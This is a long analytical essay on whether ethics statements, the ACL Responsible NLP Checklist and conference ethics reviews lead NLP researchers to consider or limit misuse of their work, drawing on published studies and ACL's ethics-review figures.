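The third aim is accountability. Nanayakkara and colleagues use the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence, which is failing to foresee and mitigate a risk, and recklessness, which is going ahead despite an unreasonable one. They suggest that researchers are less reckless if they recommend ways to mitigate the harm. This seems too generous when the recommendation is for someone else to act. Authors who describe a serious misuse and then release everything have shown that they foresaw it, which makes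 the release harder to excuse. A record of what authors foresaw could be valuable if anyone used it, but it also gives them a reason to write as little as possible.

### The charge that they are a ritual

Critics say that authors now write ethics statements because papers are expected to have them. Benotti and Blackburn, who support ethics sections, worry that supervisors will teach students to write them from a template, much like acknowledgements. They have also heard researchers call the sections a waste of time. As the statements in EthiCon became more common, their average length fell from 194 words in 2022 to 143 in 2023. The drop would fit with statements becoming a formality, but it could also mean that less enthusiastic authors had started writing them while the original ones wrote as much as before.

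Research on AI and music, where people worry about cloned voices, allows a comparison between optional and compulsory ethics statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined two conferences. One offered an optional extra page for a statement, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Of these, 29 discussed ethical implications and six only reported approval by an ethics board. The other conference required a statement, and 49 of 50 papers on AI included one, but many simply followed the wording of the instructions.

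Requiring ethics statements clearly increased their number. But the second conference's instructions covered funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and did not mention misuse. Authors who covered only those topics were following the instructions. The result therefore counts against vague or badly chosen instructions more than against compulsory statements.

Defenders of ethics statements accept much of the criticism. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists a lack of guidance, an unclear purpose, and biases among authors and referees as problems, but still describes the statements as a step towards researchers acknowledging their social responsibility. That is a reason to value the statements whether or not they prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that they do.

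Ashurst and colleagues reply that one year, with little guidance, was too short to judge the requirement. NeurIPS had told theorists they could opt out, but 75% of them still wrote something. Ashurst and colleagues also argue that good practice takes time to develop. The shorter statements in EthiCon are a little discouraging on this point, though they come from conferences with different rules.

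A better argument for asking everyone for an ethics statement is that an optional section will mostly attract people who have already thought about the subject. A computer security researcher told Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026) that the papers with the most ethical problems are by authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. We would need evidence to know whether a compulsory section makes these authors think about ethics or only adds a statement to their papers.

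### Do statements change a project or a release?

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had probably written their NeurIPS statements towards the end of their projects, since the statements described the consequences of finished work. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was well advanced. By the end of a project it is too late to choose a safer task, but writing the statement might still influence how the work is released or what the next project is.

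There is little evidence that ethics statements change the research. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 computer security researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. USENIX Security, one of the field's main conferences, had just made ethics sections compulsory, and it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly for leaving them out. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought about ethics more than for any other conference and now used those reflections as a starting point for later papers.

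These comments are encouraging, but they are people's own accounts of their thinking. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, and that participants may have given socially desirable answers. We also can't tell from the comments whether anyone withheld a tool or dropped a project.

Other interviews suggest that the habit of reflection does not spread far. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes interviews with AI researchers about the ideas of human behaviour behind their systems. Most of the researchers, 12 people, believed their work would not affect how other researchers or users saw communication between humans. The participants did not bring up the broader ethics of their work, even though AI conferences had been promoting ethics statements for several years. But the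 question was about an unintended effect, and researchers may find deliberate misuse easier to imagine.

The closest test of whether changes in the text go along with changes in the research is by Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews. They started with 1,857 papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns and that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found later versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original:

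| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Of the 229 papers with any relevant change, two thirds changed mainly in wording. This is direct evidence that authors often add or revise text about an ethical problem without changing the work. The other 76 made real changes, such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests or limiting access to data. Nishi and colleagues do not say how many of these 76 restricted a release.

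The 17% could overstate or understate the flags' effect. Some authors might have made the same changes without a flag, and there was no comparison group of unflagged papers. But authors who abandoned a project because of the flag would have left no later version to find, which may explain some of the 1,411 unmatched papers. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case changing nothing was the right response. The flags also covered a range of concerns, including fairness and privacy, so the figure for misuse alone could be quite different.

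The study also measured how researchers responded to a reviewer's objection, not to writing a statement. An objection from someone who can influence acceptance presumably affects researchers more than having to fill in a section at the end of a paper. If objections lead to practical changes in only about a sixth of cases, writing a statement probably does so less often. This inference could be wrong, mainly because people may take a risk more seriously when they discover it themselves.

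No study seems to have tested whether writing an ethics statement changes what NLP researchers release. A conference could test this by asking a random half of its authors to draft a statement several months before the deadline, then comparing how many teams in each half had restricted their data, code or models a year later. Barnett and colleagues propose that authors submit the statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. That might improve the statement, but a week is too short to change much about the research.

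### Statements written with AI

Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied their ethics sections from other papers or had language models write them. A senior researcher compared this to the way strict password rules led people to choose weaker passwords and reuse them. Another expected the problem to pass. This small set of interviews can't show how common the practice is, and few authors have a reason to admit to it.

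AI makes a good ethics statement weaker evidence of careful thought. Readers could once assume that a detailed account of a misuse had taken the authors some effort, but a language model can now produce one in seconds, including precautions the authors don't intend to take. Studies that measure the length of statements or count the harms they name will become less informative, because statements could grow longer and name more harms while authors think less.

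Researchers who use a language model to help with an ethics statement may still think about the ethics of their work. One theorist asked a model for advice because they could not tell which ethical category fitted their work. A model might well suggest a misuse that researchers had missed, and they could then change their plans. It could also help those who struggle to write about ethics in English. Some researchers have told Benotti and Blackburn that they know enough English for technical writing but not for discussing benefits and harms. At ACL 2021, 9% of papers whose first author was in China had an ethics section, compared with 25% of those from the United States, and language may explain part of that difference.

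To tell whether a statement means anything, reviewers can look for a precaution they can check. If the paper on the style-matching program says the model has been withheld, they can check whether it is online. If it isn't, it makes little difference who wrote the sentence.

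## Do compulsory checklists make authors consider misuse?

Unlike the ethics section, the Responsible NLP Checklist is compulsory for anyone who submits a paper through ACL Rolling Review (ARR). But it may not make authors think about misuse, because they can complete much of it by pointing to sections they have already written.

The program chairs of NAACL 2022, an ACL conference, developed the checklist with several colleagues. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains that earlier organisers wanted reviewers to flag ethical problems sooner and more consistently. The chairs drew on the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, a checklist by Rogers and colleagues on using data responsibly, and a checklist on reproducibility (reporting enough detail for others to repeat an experiment).

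The checklist has 18 questions in five parts. Part A, on limitations and risks, applies to every paper. The others cover artefacts (B), experiments (C), annotators and human participants (D) and the use of AI assistants (E). Three questions bear most directly on misuse:

- A2: whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work.
- B3: whether they used other people's artefacts as intended, and specified an intended use for their own.
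- B4: whether they discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and details that identify people, and how they protected those people.

ACL Rolling Review's guidance on question A2 lists disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of risks. It also lists unfairness and the environmental impact of training large models, so an author who writes a paragraph about electricity use can truthfully answer "Yes" without having considered misuse. The summary of the checklist on ACL's *Researchers* page mentions "misuse risks", but A2 itself does not.

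Authors who answer "Yes" to a question say where in the paper the information is. Those who answer "No" give a reason or supply what is missing. A "No" is not grounds for rejection, but ARR can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically give neither sections nor reasons. Authors can truthfully answer "Yes" to A2 and still release everything, just as they can after writing an ethics statement.

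### The forms from EMNLP 2025

Until recently, usually only the people handling a submission saw the completed form. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review (ARR) announced that it would publish the forms of papers accepted at that conference and later ones. ARR hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew others would see their answers, and warned that misleading answers could lead to rejection without review. ARR has continued to publish the forms. The one that Zhao, Wang and colleagues completed for an ACL 2026 paper, *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), has the same wording for A2.

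In August 2026, Nusrath Jinnath and Wei Zhao published *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, the first analysis of the EMNLP 2025 forms. They collected 3,214 forms, 1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a companion publication for papers that usually make a narrower contribution. A program converted each form to text, then a language model read the ticked boxes from an image of the page and tidied the written answers. They checked 2,911 items by hand and found three errors, so the extraction seems reliable.

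Their main conclusions are that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the reasons for answering "No" were very short or missing. On A2, 17.1% of the authors who answered "No" gave no reason. The Findings forms had similar problems.

### Did half the authors dismiss the risks?

The 53% figure probably covers every paper without a "Yes" answer to A2, which would be about 959 papers in the main conference. But Jinnath and Zhao analysed only 223 "No" answers to A2, or 12% of the 1,809 forms. Most of the other 736 or so forms, about 41%, would then have been marked "N/A" (not applicable) or left blank for A2.

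Authors can leave questions blank, and the key on the form by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, has a separate symbol for this. Jinnath and Zhao report exactly 23 answers for each form (the 18 questions plus a box at the head of each part), and their percentages for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" add up to 100%, so they seem to have counted any blanks as one of those three answers.

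Even a "No" does not mean that the authors dismissed the risks, since the question is whether they *discussed* any. Li and colleagues answered "No" for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, and began their explanation with the debatable reason that the work was solely for releasing benchmark data. "N/A" is harder to defend because A2 applies to every submission. Some authors who chose it probably did brush the question aside, but others may have worked on theory and seen no particular risk to discuss.

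The 17.1% that gave no reason for answering "No" to A2 are about 38 papers, or 2% of the main conference. Jinnath and Zhao describe their authors as claiming that their work carries no risks, but these authors only ticked "No" and made no such claim.

Their test of the reasons is also crude, as they partly acknowledge. They counted a reason as adequate if it had more than ten words and as a failure if it had fewer. One of the reasons they reprint, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail, although it answers the question. When the checklist was introduced, NAACL told authors that it did not expect long justifications. The more reliable finding is that 213 of the 2,074 "No" answers, about 10%, came with no reason.

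Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. An author might say that the work used no artefacts and then say that the paper documents them. The study's abstract reports such contradictions in 6% of forms, but its main text reports them in 15.5% of forms for the main conference and 18.1% for Findings. The 15.5% is more credible because it matches a count of 281 papers out of 1,809, and nothing in the study explains the 6%. The form's design is partly responsible for the contradictions, since it could hide questions that no longer apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

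The "Yes" answers may deserve more suspicion than the "No" answers. Some authors answered "Yes" to A2 and pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical weaknesses. Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, pointed to their ethics statement, as the instructions ask, but such an answer gives readers only a place to look. Jinnath and Zhao have linked most of the answers to the text of the cited sections, so somebody could now count how many "Yes" answers lead to a passage about deliberate misuse, which would be much more informative than the 53%.

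It is also too early to judge whether publishing the forms makes authors more careful. ARR announced the change in June 2025 to authors planning to send their papers and existing reviews to EMNLP. Some of them had probably filled in the form before they knew it would be public. Authors at later conferences had more warning, so comparing their answers with those from EMNLP 2025 would be a fairer test.

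### Eight questions about dual use

If A2 is too broad to make authors think about misuse, more specific questions might do better. Kaffee and colleagues proposed eight, labelled C1 to C8, and wanted conferences to add them to existing forms such as the ARR checklist. They based the questions about harms on their survey participants' fears.

Suppose a team has trained a model to recognise the code words that people use to sell illegal drugs on online forums, and has built a dataset of 8,000 labelled posts. Its answers might look like this:

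| | Question, in short | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Did you state the intended use? | Yes. Forum moderators can use it to find drug adverts. |
| C2 | Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes. Police could retrain it on the code words of protesters. |
| C3 | Could it have a military application? | Possibly. An army could use it to search intercepted messages. |
| C4 | Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups? | Yes. In some countries, gay people use code words to meet safely. |
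| C5 | Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | Not directly, but a propagandist could test which wording moderators would miss. |
| C6 | Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Yes. The university helped us set up an application process for the data. |
| C7 | Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse? | No. Our training covered consent and data protection. |
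| C8 | Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them? | No. The board considered only the treatment of our annotators. |

C2 to C5 improve on A2. The team could have answered A2 by noting that the model might wrongly accuse innocent users, and never thought about protesters. The specific questions in C2 to C5 make that oversight harder. Kaffee and colleagues also suggest using these questions when choosing a project.

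However, the answer to most of these four questions will be "Yes" for almost any general-purpose tool. A large language model can assist with surveillance, military work, oppression and manipulation, and a good translation system can too, to some extent. Authors do not have to say how likely the misuse is, how much their work adds to what misusers can already do, or what they changed as a result. If nearly everyone answers "Yes", the answers will not help reviewers identify dangerous papers.

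The questions also leave out crime. Kaffee and colleagues considered it too wide a topic and thought the other questions could cover it, but they may not cover it well. Using generated messages to trick pensioners out of their savings is manipulation, but the examples in C5 are spreading disinformation and polarising people. Fraud seems too common a fear about text generators to leave to the author's interpretation.

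C7 and C8 are mostly about the author's institution. An author will give the same answer to C7 for a spelling checker as for a tool that unmasks anonymous writers. Taken together, the answers could still show a conference how many of its authors have no access to training or review.

No conference seems to have adopted the eight questions. The ARR checklist partly overlaps with them, because B3 includes intended use and the guidance on A2 includes dual use among the things authors should consider. But the guidance defines dual use broadly enough to include harm from a system that works as intended, or from one that makes mistakes. ARR revised the checklist in 2024, the year after Kaffee and colleagues published theirs, and the current form has no separate questions about surveillance, military use, oppression or manipulation. No one seems to have tested whether authors who answer the eight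 questions release their work differently.

### What an older checklist changed

The best evidence on whether a form can change NLP papers comes from the reproducibility checklist, which ACL conferences introduced in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018. Reporting seemed to have increased for eight of the ten items they could compare.

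Some of this increase may not be real, because the later figures are authors' own claims. Magnusson and colleagues mention a similar form at NeurIPS in 2019, where authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions. The figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. Still, an increase is plausible, because most of the items are facts that authors already have, such as a model's settings or the number of examples in a dataset, and authors may need only a reminder to include them.

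The initial improvement also seems to have levelled off, as answers varied little between the four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues saw no sign that more authors were releasing code, and only 45.9% said they had linked to it. Releasing code takes work and sometimes an employer's permission, so it resembles preventing misuse more closely than reporting a number does. Authors who consider misuse have to work out something they don't yet know, and then perhaps give something up.

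At EMNLP 2021, 7.3% of authors answered "Yes" to every question, and their acceptance rate was 6.7 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of them were just trying to get through the submission process. Authors' comments showed that some had ticked "No" when they meant "not applicable", which is another reason to be cautious about the answers to A2.

At the two conferences that asked reviewers about the form, 17.0% found it very useful for evaluating a submission and 59.9% found it somewhat useful. But they were judging questions whose answers they could look for in the paper, and it is much harder to tell whether an author has overlooked a misuse.

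Reproducibility can also conflict with preventing misuse. Magnusson and colleagues want conferences to reward authors for releasing code, which authors worried about misuse may need to withhold. Reviewers rated papers without a link to code 0.30 points lower for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but conferences accepted them at nearly the same rate as papers with a link. This is mildly reassuring for authors who want to restrict access, although concern about misuse probably explains few of the missing links.

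### Passing responsibility along

Widder and Nafus (2022) make a more basic criticism in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. They argue that checklists assume the people filling them in know how others will use their work and can do something about it. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants usually recognised possible harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job.

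People who built general tools tended to leave the problem of misuse to whoever applied the tools. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a demonstration translation system thought final responsibility lay with the client who put it into service. A developer closer to the end use, whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad to have program managers between him and the users.

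A form can make it easier to leave the question of misuse to someone else. A dataset's author can write under B3 that it is for research only and might feel that this settles the matter, while the next developer assumes that the author has already thought about the risks. Widder and Nafus found that teams often gave the ethics paperwork itself to contractors, one of whom was frustrated at having to finish such tasks for a team he had joined only temporarily. In NLP, the job could easily fall to the most junior author on the night of the deadline, or to software. Jinnath and Zhao mention a tool that drafts authors' checklist answers from their paper.

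Most of the people interviewed worked outside universities. An academic who releases a dataset usually has more say over the release than an employee does, but academics are also further from the eventual users, and participants felt least responsible when they were far from users.

Kaffee and colleagues cite this criticism and say they tried to take it into account. They reply that a checklist can only start a conversation, and that it helps researchers new to the subject. That seems right, since the invented team might never have thought of protesters without C2. But a starting point is useful only if a conversation follows, and none of the eight questions requires the team to discuss its answers with anyone who could object to the release.

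When Widder and Nafus's participants did act, forms had little to do with it. A client asked one woman's team to build software to track garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the system would count their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Another participant's team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies faces. He knew others could still train such a system, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

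## Do conference ethics reviews stop or change harmful work?

Unlike a checklist, an ethics review involves a person who can object to a paper before a conference publishes it. ACL's conferences have run such reviews since EMNLP 2020. But researchers have usually finished the work by the time their paper reaches an ethics review, so the conference can only decide whether to publish the paper and on what conditions.

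### From a flag to a decision

Suppose the team with the dataset of code words for illegal drugs submits its paper through ACL Rolling Review (ARR). ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* and ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, which covers the 2025 conference, describe roughly this process:

1. A reviewer, or the action editor who oversees the reviews, flags the paper and gives a reason, such as the risk that police could retrain the model on protesters' code words.
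2. One of the ethics chairs decides whether the paper needs a full ethics review. The 2025 chairs aimed to do this within 48 hours.
3. One or two ethics reviewers read the paper. They preferably work in a different country from the authors, which limits pressure from governments and institutions. They must relate each problem to ACL's code of ethics and suggest a remedy.
4. The ethics chairs make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who run the conference. The programme chairs accept the paper, accept it conditionally or reject it.
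5. If the acceptance is conditional, the authors revise the paper and somebody checks the new version before publication.

About 4% of submissions get a full ethics review. ACL says it is "sorely lacking" the people to do all the ethics reviewing it wants.

The conference could accept the paper on condition that the team takes the 8,000 posts offline. But if it rejects the paper, the team can publish somewhere else.

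### ACL's figures

ACL's ethics committee asks the chairs of each conference to record what happened to flagged papers. These are the entries with figures in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
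| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | Not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The EMNLP 2021 figures look inconsistent because they list 145 conditional acceptances but only 76 reviews. Perhaps somebody swapped the two numbers, or the chairs set conditions for many papers without a full review.

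EMNLP 2023 has two rejections, but according to the remarks beside them, no paper was ultimately rejected for ethical reasons. The remarks also mention 13 papers with no ethical problems and 13 that their authors withdrew or the conference rejected without review. With the 55 conditional acceptances and the two rejections, these add up to exactly 83, so the two rejections were probably recommendations that the conference did not follow.

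The NAACL 2021 figures are also recommendations. The ethics chairs say they recommended conditional acceptance for 15 papers and rejection for four, and left the decisions to others. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that the programme chairs conditionally accepted only seven papers, six of which eventually got in. The zeros for EACL 2026 come from an ethics chair who was not entirely sure of them. Seven other conferences, including ACL 2022 and ACL 2023, are listed without figures.

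Even with these errors, conferences clearly reject few papers on ethical grounds. The table lists 26 rejections, including the recommendations, among 2,051 flagged papers, or 1.3%. EMNLP 2020 rejected a much larger share, but it flagged only 15 papers and appointed its ethics chairs after the ordinary reviews ended.

Ethics may influence more rejections than the table records, because ordinary reviewers can also reject a paper partly for ethical reasons. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) says the ACL-IJCNLP 2021 ethics committee rejected no papers, but would have rejected several if the ordinary reviewers had not already done so. Some authors may also decide not to submit a paper they expect to fail. No one seems to have measured this.

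Conditional acceptance is more common, and it gives authors a strong reason to meet the conference's requests, but its value depends on what those requests are. Of the 154 papers that went through ethics review for ACL 2025, 24 had no real problems and 68 had only minor ones, so most of the reviews were unlikely to lead to serious demands.

### What reviewers objected to

ACL does not publish a count of flags by subject, so we can't tell how many of the 2,051 concerned misuse. Accounts of individual conferences suggest that misuse was a common worry but often not the reason a paper was held up.

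The ethics chairs of NAACL 2021 recommended rejecting some papers and accepting others only conditionally. The programme chairs sorted most of these papers into three groups: those with too little thought about the implications of the research, those that may have breached copyright or a website's terms, and those that raised concerns about the treatment of people such as paid annotators (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*). Misuse belongs in the first group. But most of the papers that were accepted conditionally had to clarify how the researchers had treated participants, whether an ethics board had approved the study, or whether the data collection complied with websites' terms.

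The programme chairs reprint one letter that raised misuse. Its questions to the authors included "What kinds of malicious use possibilities should regulators be aware of?" For the paper to be accepted, the authors had to provide "a more robust discussion of ethical considerations". They did not have to withhold anything, so a few good paragraphs would have met the condition.

At ACL-IJCNLP 2021, misuse came up so often that the ethics committee wrote a standard text about dual use, as it did for annotators' pay, privacy and copyright. About 115 papers had only common problems like these, and each got one reviewer instead of two. The standard texts saved time, which a small committee with 247 papers needed. But the drug-code team probably wouldn't learn anything about protesters from a standard warning about dual use.

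In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The most common concern was inappropriate applications and impact (52 papers), followed by privacy and security (51). The first category is broader than misuse, since it can cover systems whose intended use is harmful, such as police profiling. Reviewers flagged another 47 papers for research integrity problems such as plagiarism, which the ethics reviewers were not supposed to handle.

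Reviewers and area chairs at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, flagged 45 papers, most often because the authors had not mentioned review by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025).

### The limit on future uses

ACL tells conference organisers to make clear that ethics chairs review only "how the research was done", not "future uses beyond what authors discuss". Read literally, this would let the drug-code team keep the effect on protesters out of the ethics review by not mentioning protesters in the paper. The less a team had thought about misuse, the narrower its review would be.

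The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) say that a dataset on a sensitive topic does not automatically need a full review, even though its potential dual use may cause concern. The same applies to work in a high-stakes area, such as predicting criminality. The guidelines do call for a review if, for instance, the work involves a marginalised community and might lack adequate safeguards.

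They gave this advice because a "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no justification, and others had been flagged only for lacking an optional ethics section. Almost any NLP paper could conceivably be misused, so reviewing all of them would be impossible. Still, an outsider could help most with misuse, because authors know what they paid their annotators but may never have thought about what a police force would do with their model.

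ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* gives ethics reviewers more discretion. It lists dual use among the problems they may raise, including a paper's failure to consider how applications could harm people or to discuss how to reduce that harm. One of its model reviews is about a system that could reveal that someone is gay or transgender. The imagined reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and writes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

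That remedy could hinder misuse, unlike an extra paragraph. But the paper would reach this reviewer only if somebody flagged it and an ethics chair considered the future use in scope. ACL should settle which of the two instructions applies, because the decision may now depend on which page a chair has read.

The same guidelines define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of NLP research. This definition protects authors from a reviewer's personal dislikes, but it also means a sentiment classifier for Uyghur posts might raise no issue, because sentiment analysis is one of the most common tasks in the field.

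### Which papers get flagged

Ethics review also depends on ordinary reviewers noticing problems, which they do very inconsistently. In a NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not completely random. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

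Some of the disagreement came from mistaken flags. Among papers that got two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. Bengio and colleagues mention that some reviewers flagged papers because they thought the results were poorly presented.

The missed papers matter more for preventing misuse. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They also found papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A keyword search is crude, but it doesn't depend on the mood or interests of three or four reviewers. ACL could search for terms such as "author identification" or "censorship".

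Ethics reviews at NeurIPS had mild consequences for authors. The organisers intended the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". They accepted eight papers conditionally, all of which got in, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. In many cases the ethics reviewers only wanted more discussion. In others they recommended new experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on who could get the data or code. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many authors restricted access.

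Flagged papers were accepted less often than submissions overall (16% versus 25.6%). This is weak evidence that the flags had any effect, since reviewers may have been more likely to flag papers they already considered poor.

Authors whose papers are rejected can take them to another conference, where the new reviewers may not notice the problem. Nishi and colleagues found that only 17% of resubmitted ICLR papers had changed their methods or procedures in response to an ethics flag. They also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of those concessions were missing from later versions. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, so the authors could easily treat it as one person's opinion.

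Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier ethics flags, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the issue without seeing the old review. This seems worthwhile, because it takes little work and makes it harder to escape a flag by resubmitting. But it relies on authors' honesty, and it would not affect a team that puts its paper and model online without submitting to a conference.

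### Education or gatekeeping?

The organisers of NAACL 2021 drew different conclusions from its ethics reviews. The ethics chairs, Karën Fort and Emily Bender, saw ethics review mainly as education. Their committee of 40 people from 22 countries reviewed even papers the conference was likely to reject, so that those authors would get advice too. Fort and Bender thought it was impossible to catch every paper that somebody might consider unethical, and that a punitive process would be counterproductive.

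The programme chairs called the process highly valuable but very hard to carry out well. They thought a conference was the wrong place for it, because the review lasts only a few weeks and begins after the studies are finished. Some problems needed only a longer discussion, but others would have required the authors to rethink the research. A university ethics board can spend weeks or months discussing a study with the researchers before it starts. The chairs wanted to leave ethical approval to these boards and questions about websites' terms to universities' lawyers. For authors who have neither, they suggested a permanent ACL board.

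The ethics chairs answered that a university board decides whether researchers should do a study, while a conference decides whether to publish it. The programme chairs thought these were essentially the same question, but for misuse they are clearly different. A board might reasonably approve paying people to label posts about a protest, even though releasing the finished classifier could be a bad idea.

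Bender (2024) develops the defence of ethics review further in slides for a talk, *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*. Bender says that university boards often miss the people whom language technology affects, whereas NAACL 2021 asked reviewers, among other things, whether a paper addressed harms from potential misuse. Bender also argues that rejecting a paper on ethical grounds is not censorship, because judging papers is what conferences are for.

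The programme chairs are right about timing, though, and the ethics chairs partly agree. The ethics chairs write that if researchers violated people's privacy to get their data, nothing in an ethics section can remedy it. An ethics section also can't remedy the release of a dangerous model that is already online.

In one case from Bender's slides, objections came earlier. The organisers of a 2020 competition invited teams to predict intellectual ability and personality from text. After criticism on a mailing list and Twitter, the organisers gave the task a more technical title and the conference held a panel discussion about it, but the competition went ahead.

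If ethics review is mainly education, it should be judged by whether authors do better next time, and there is little evidence on this. At ACL 2021, papers flagged for ethics review named harms more often than other papers did, but they may have been riskier. Nishi and colleagues talked to three researchers whose ICLR papers had been flagged, and they did not seem to have learned much. One said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip. Twenty-two others did not respond, so this is weak evidence.

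### How rarely NLP papers report formal approval

The programme chairs' alternative would work only if NLP researchers submitted their work to ethics boards, and in 2021 few of them did. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched papers in ACL's online archive for terms such as "review board" and "ethics committee", then checked many of the matches by hand. They found that researchers had sought approval for fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35% of papers mentioned such a review.

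Many NLP papers involve no participants and need no approval, so these percentages exaggerate the neglect. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) offers a fairer comparison because it looked at papers that had used crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Of the 703 such papers it identified at three leading NLP conferences, only 14 (2%) mentioned that a board had approved or exempted the research. Some authors may have got approval without reporting it, although Santy and colleagues consider this very unlikely.

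The approvals that researchers did get had little to do with misuse. Santy and colleagues examined 58 non-workshop papers that mentioned approval. The approval covered data collection in 24 of them, annotation in 20, and scraping data from websites in seven. Only one paper had approval for putting an existing dataset to a new use, and only one for an entire system.

These figures are old, and conferences have since started asking about review board approval, for example in the Responsible NLP Checklist. More authors have probably sought approval as a result, but that would mainly protect study participants.

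### Review before the funding arrives

Stanford University has tried to combine the early timing of a university ethics board with the broader scope of a conference review in its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. The review covers risks to society that an ordinary ethics board does not. Researchers applying for certain grants, including those from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), must complete it before they receive any money.

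In the review process Stanford HAI (2024) describes, applicants write a statement about the risks of their project, whom it could affect and what they will do about each risk. A panel of experts from different fields then comments on the plan, asks questions and points out risks the applicants missed. The applicants revise their plans in response. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

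The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. Stanford University reports that in a survey of researchers who had been through the process, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to submit future projects to it (87% to 100%). These wide intervals are consistent with a sample of 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence.

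The Stanford result is more promising than the ICLR figure of 17%, but it relies on the researchers' own impressions, whereas the ICLR figure comes from the papers themselves. The Stanford researchers may have wanted to be polite about a panel linked to their funding. "Influenced" could also mean anything from adding a sentence to abandoning a dataset.

By November 2024, the Stanford review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%. A panel with a broad remit will therefore raise misuse often, even when reviewing university researchers who presumably mean well, but these figures don't measure how many of the projects were likely to be misused.

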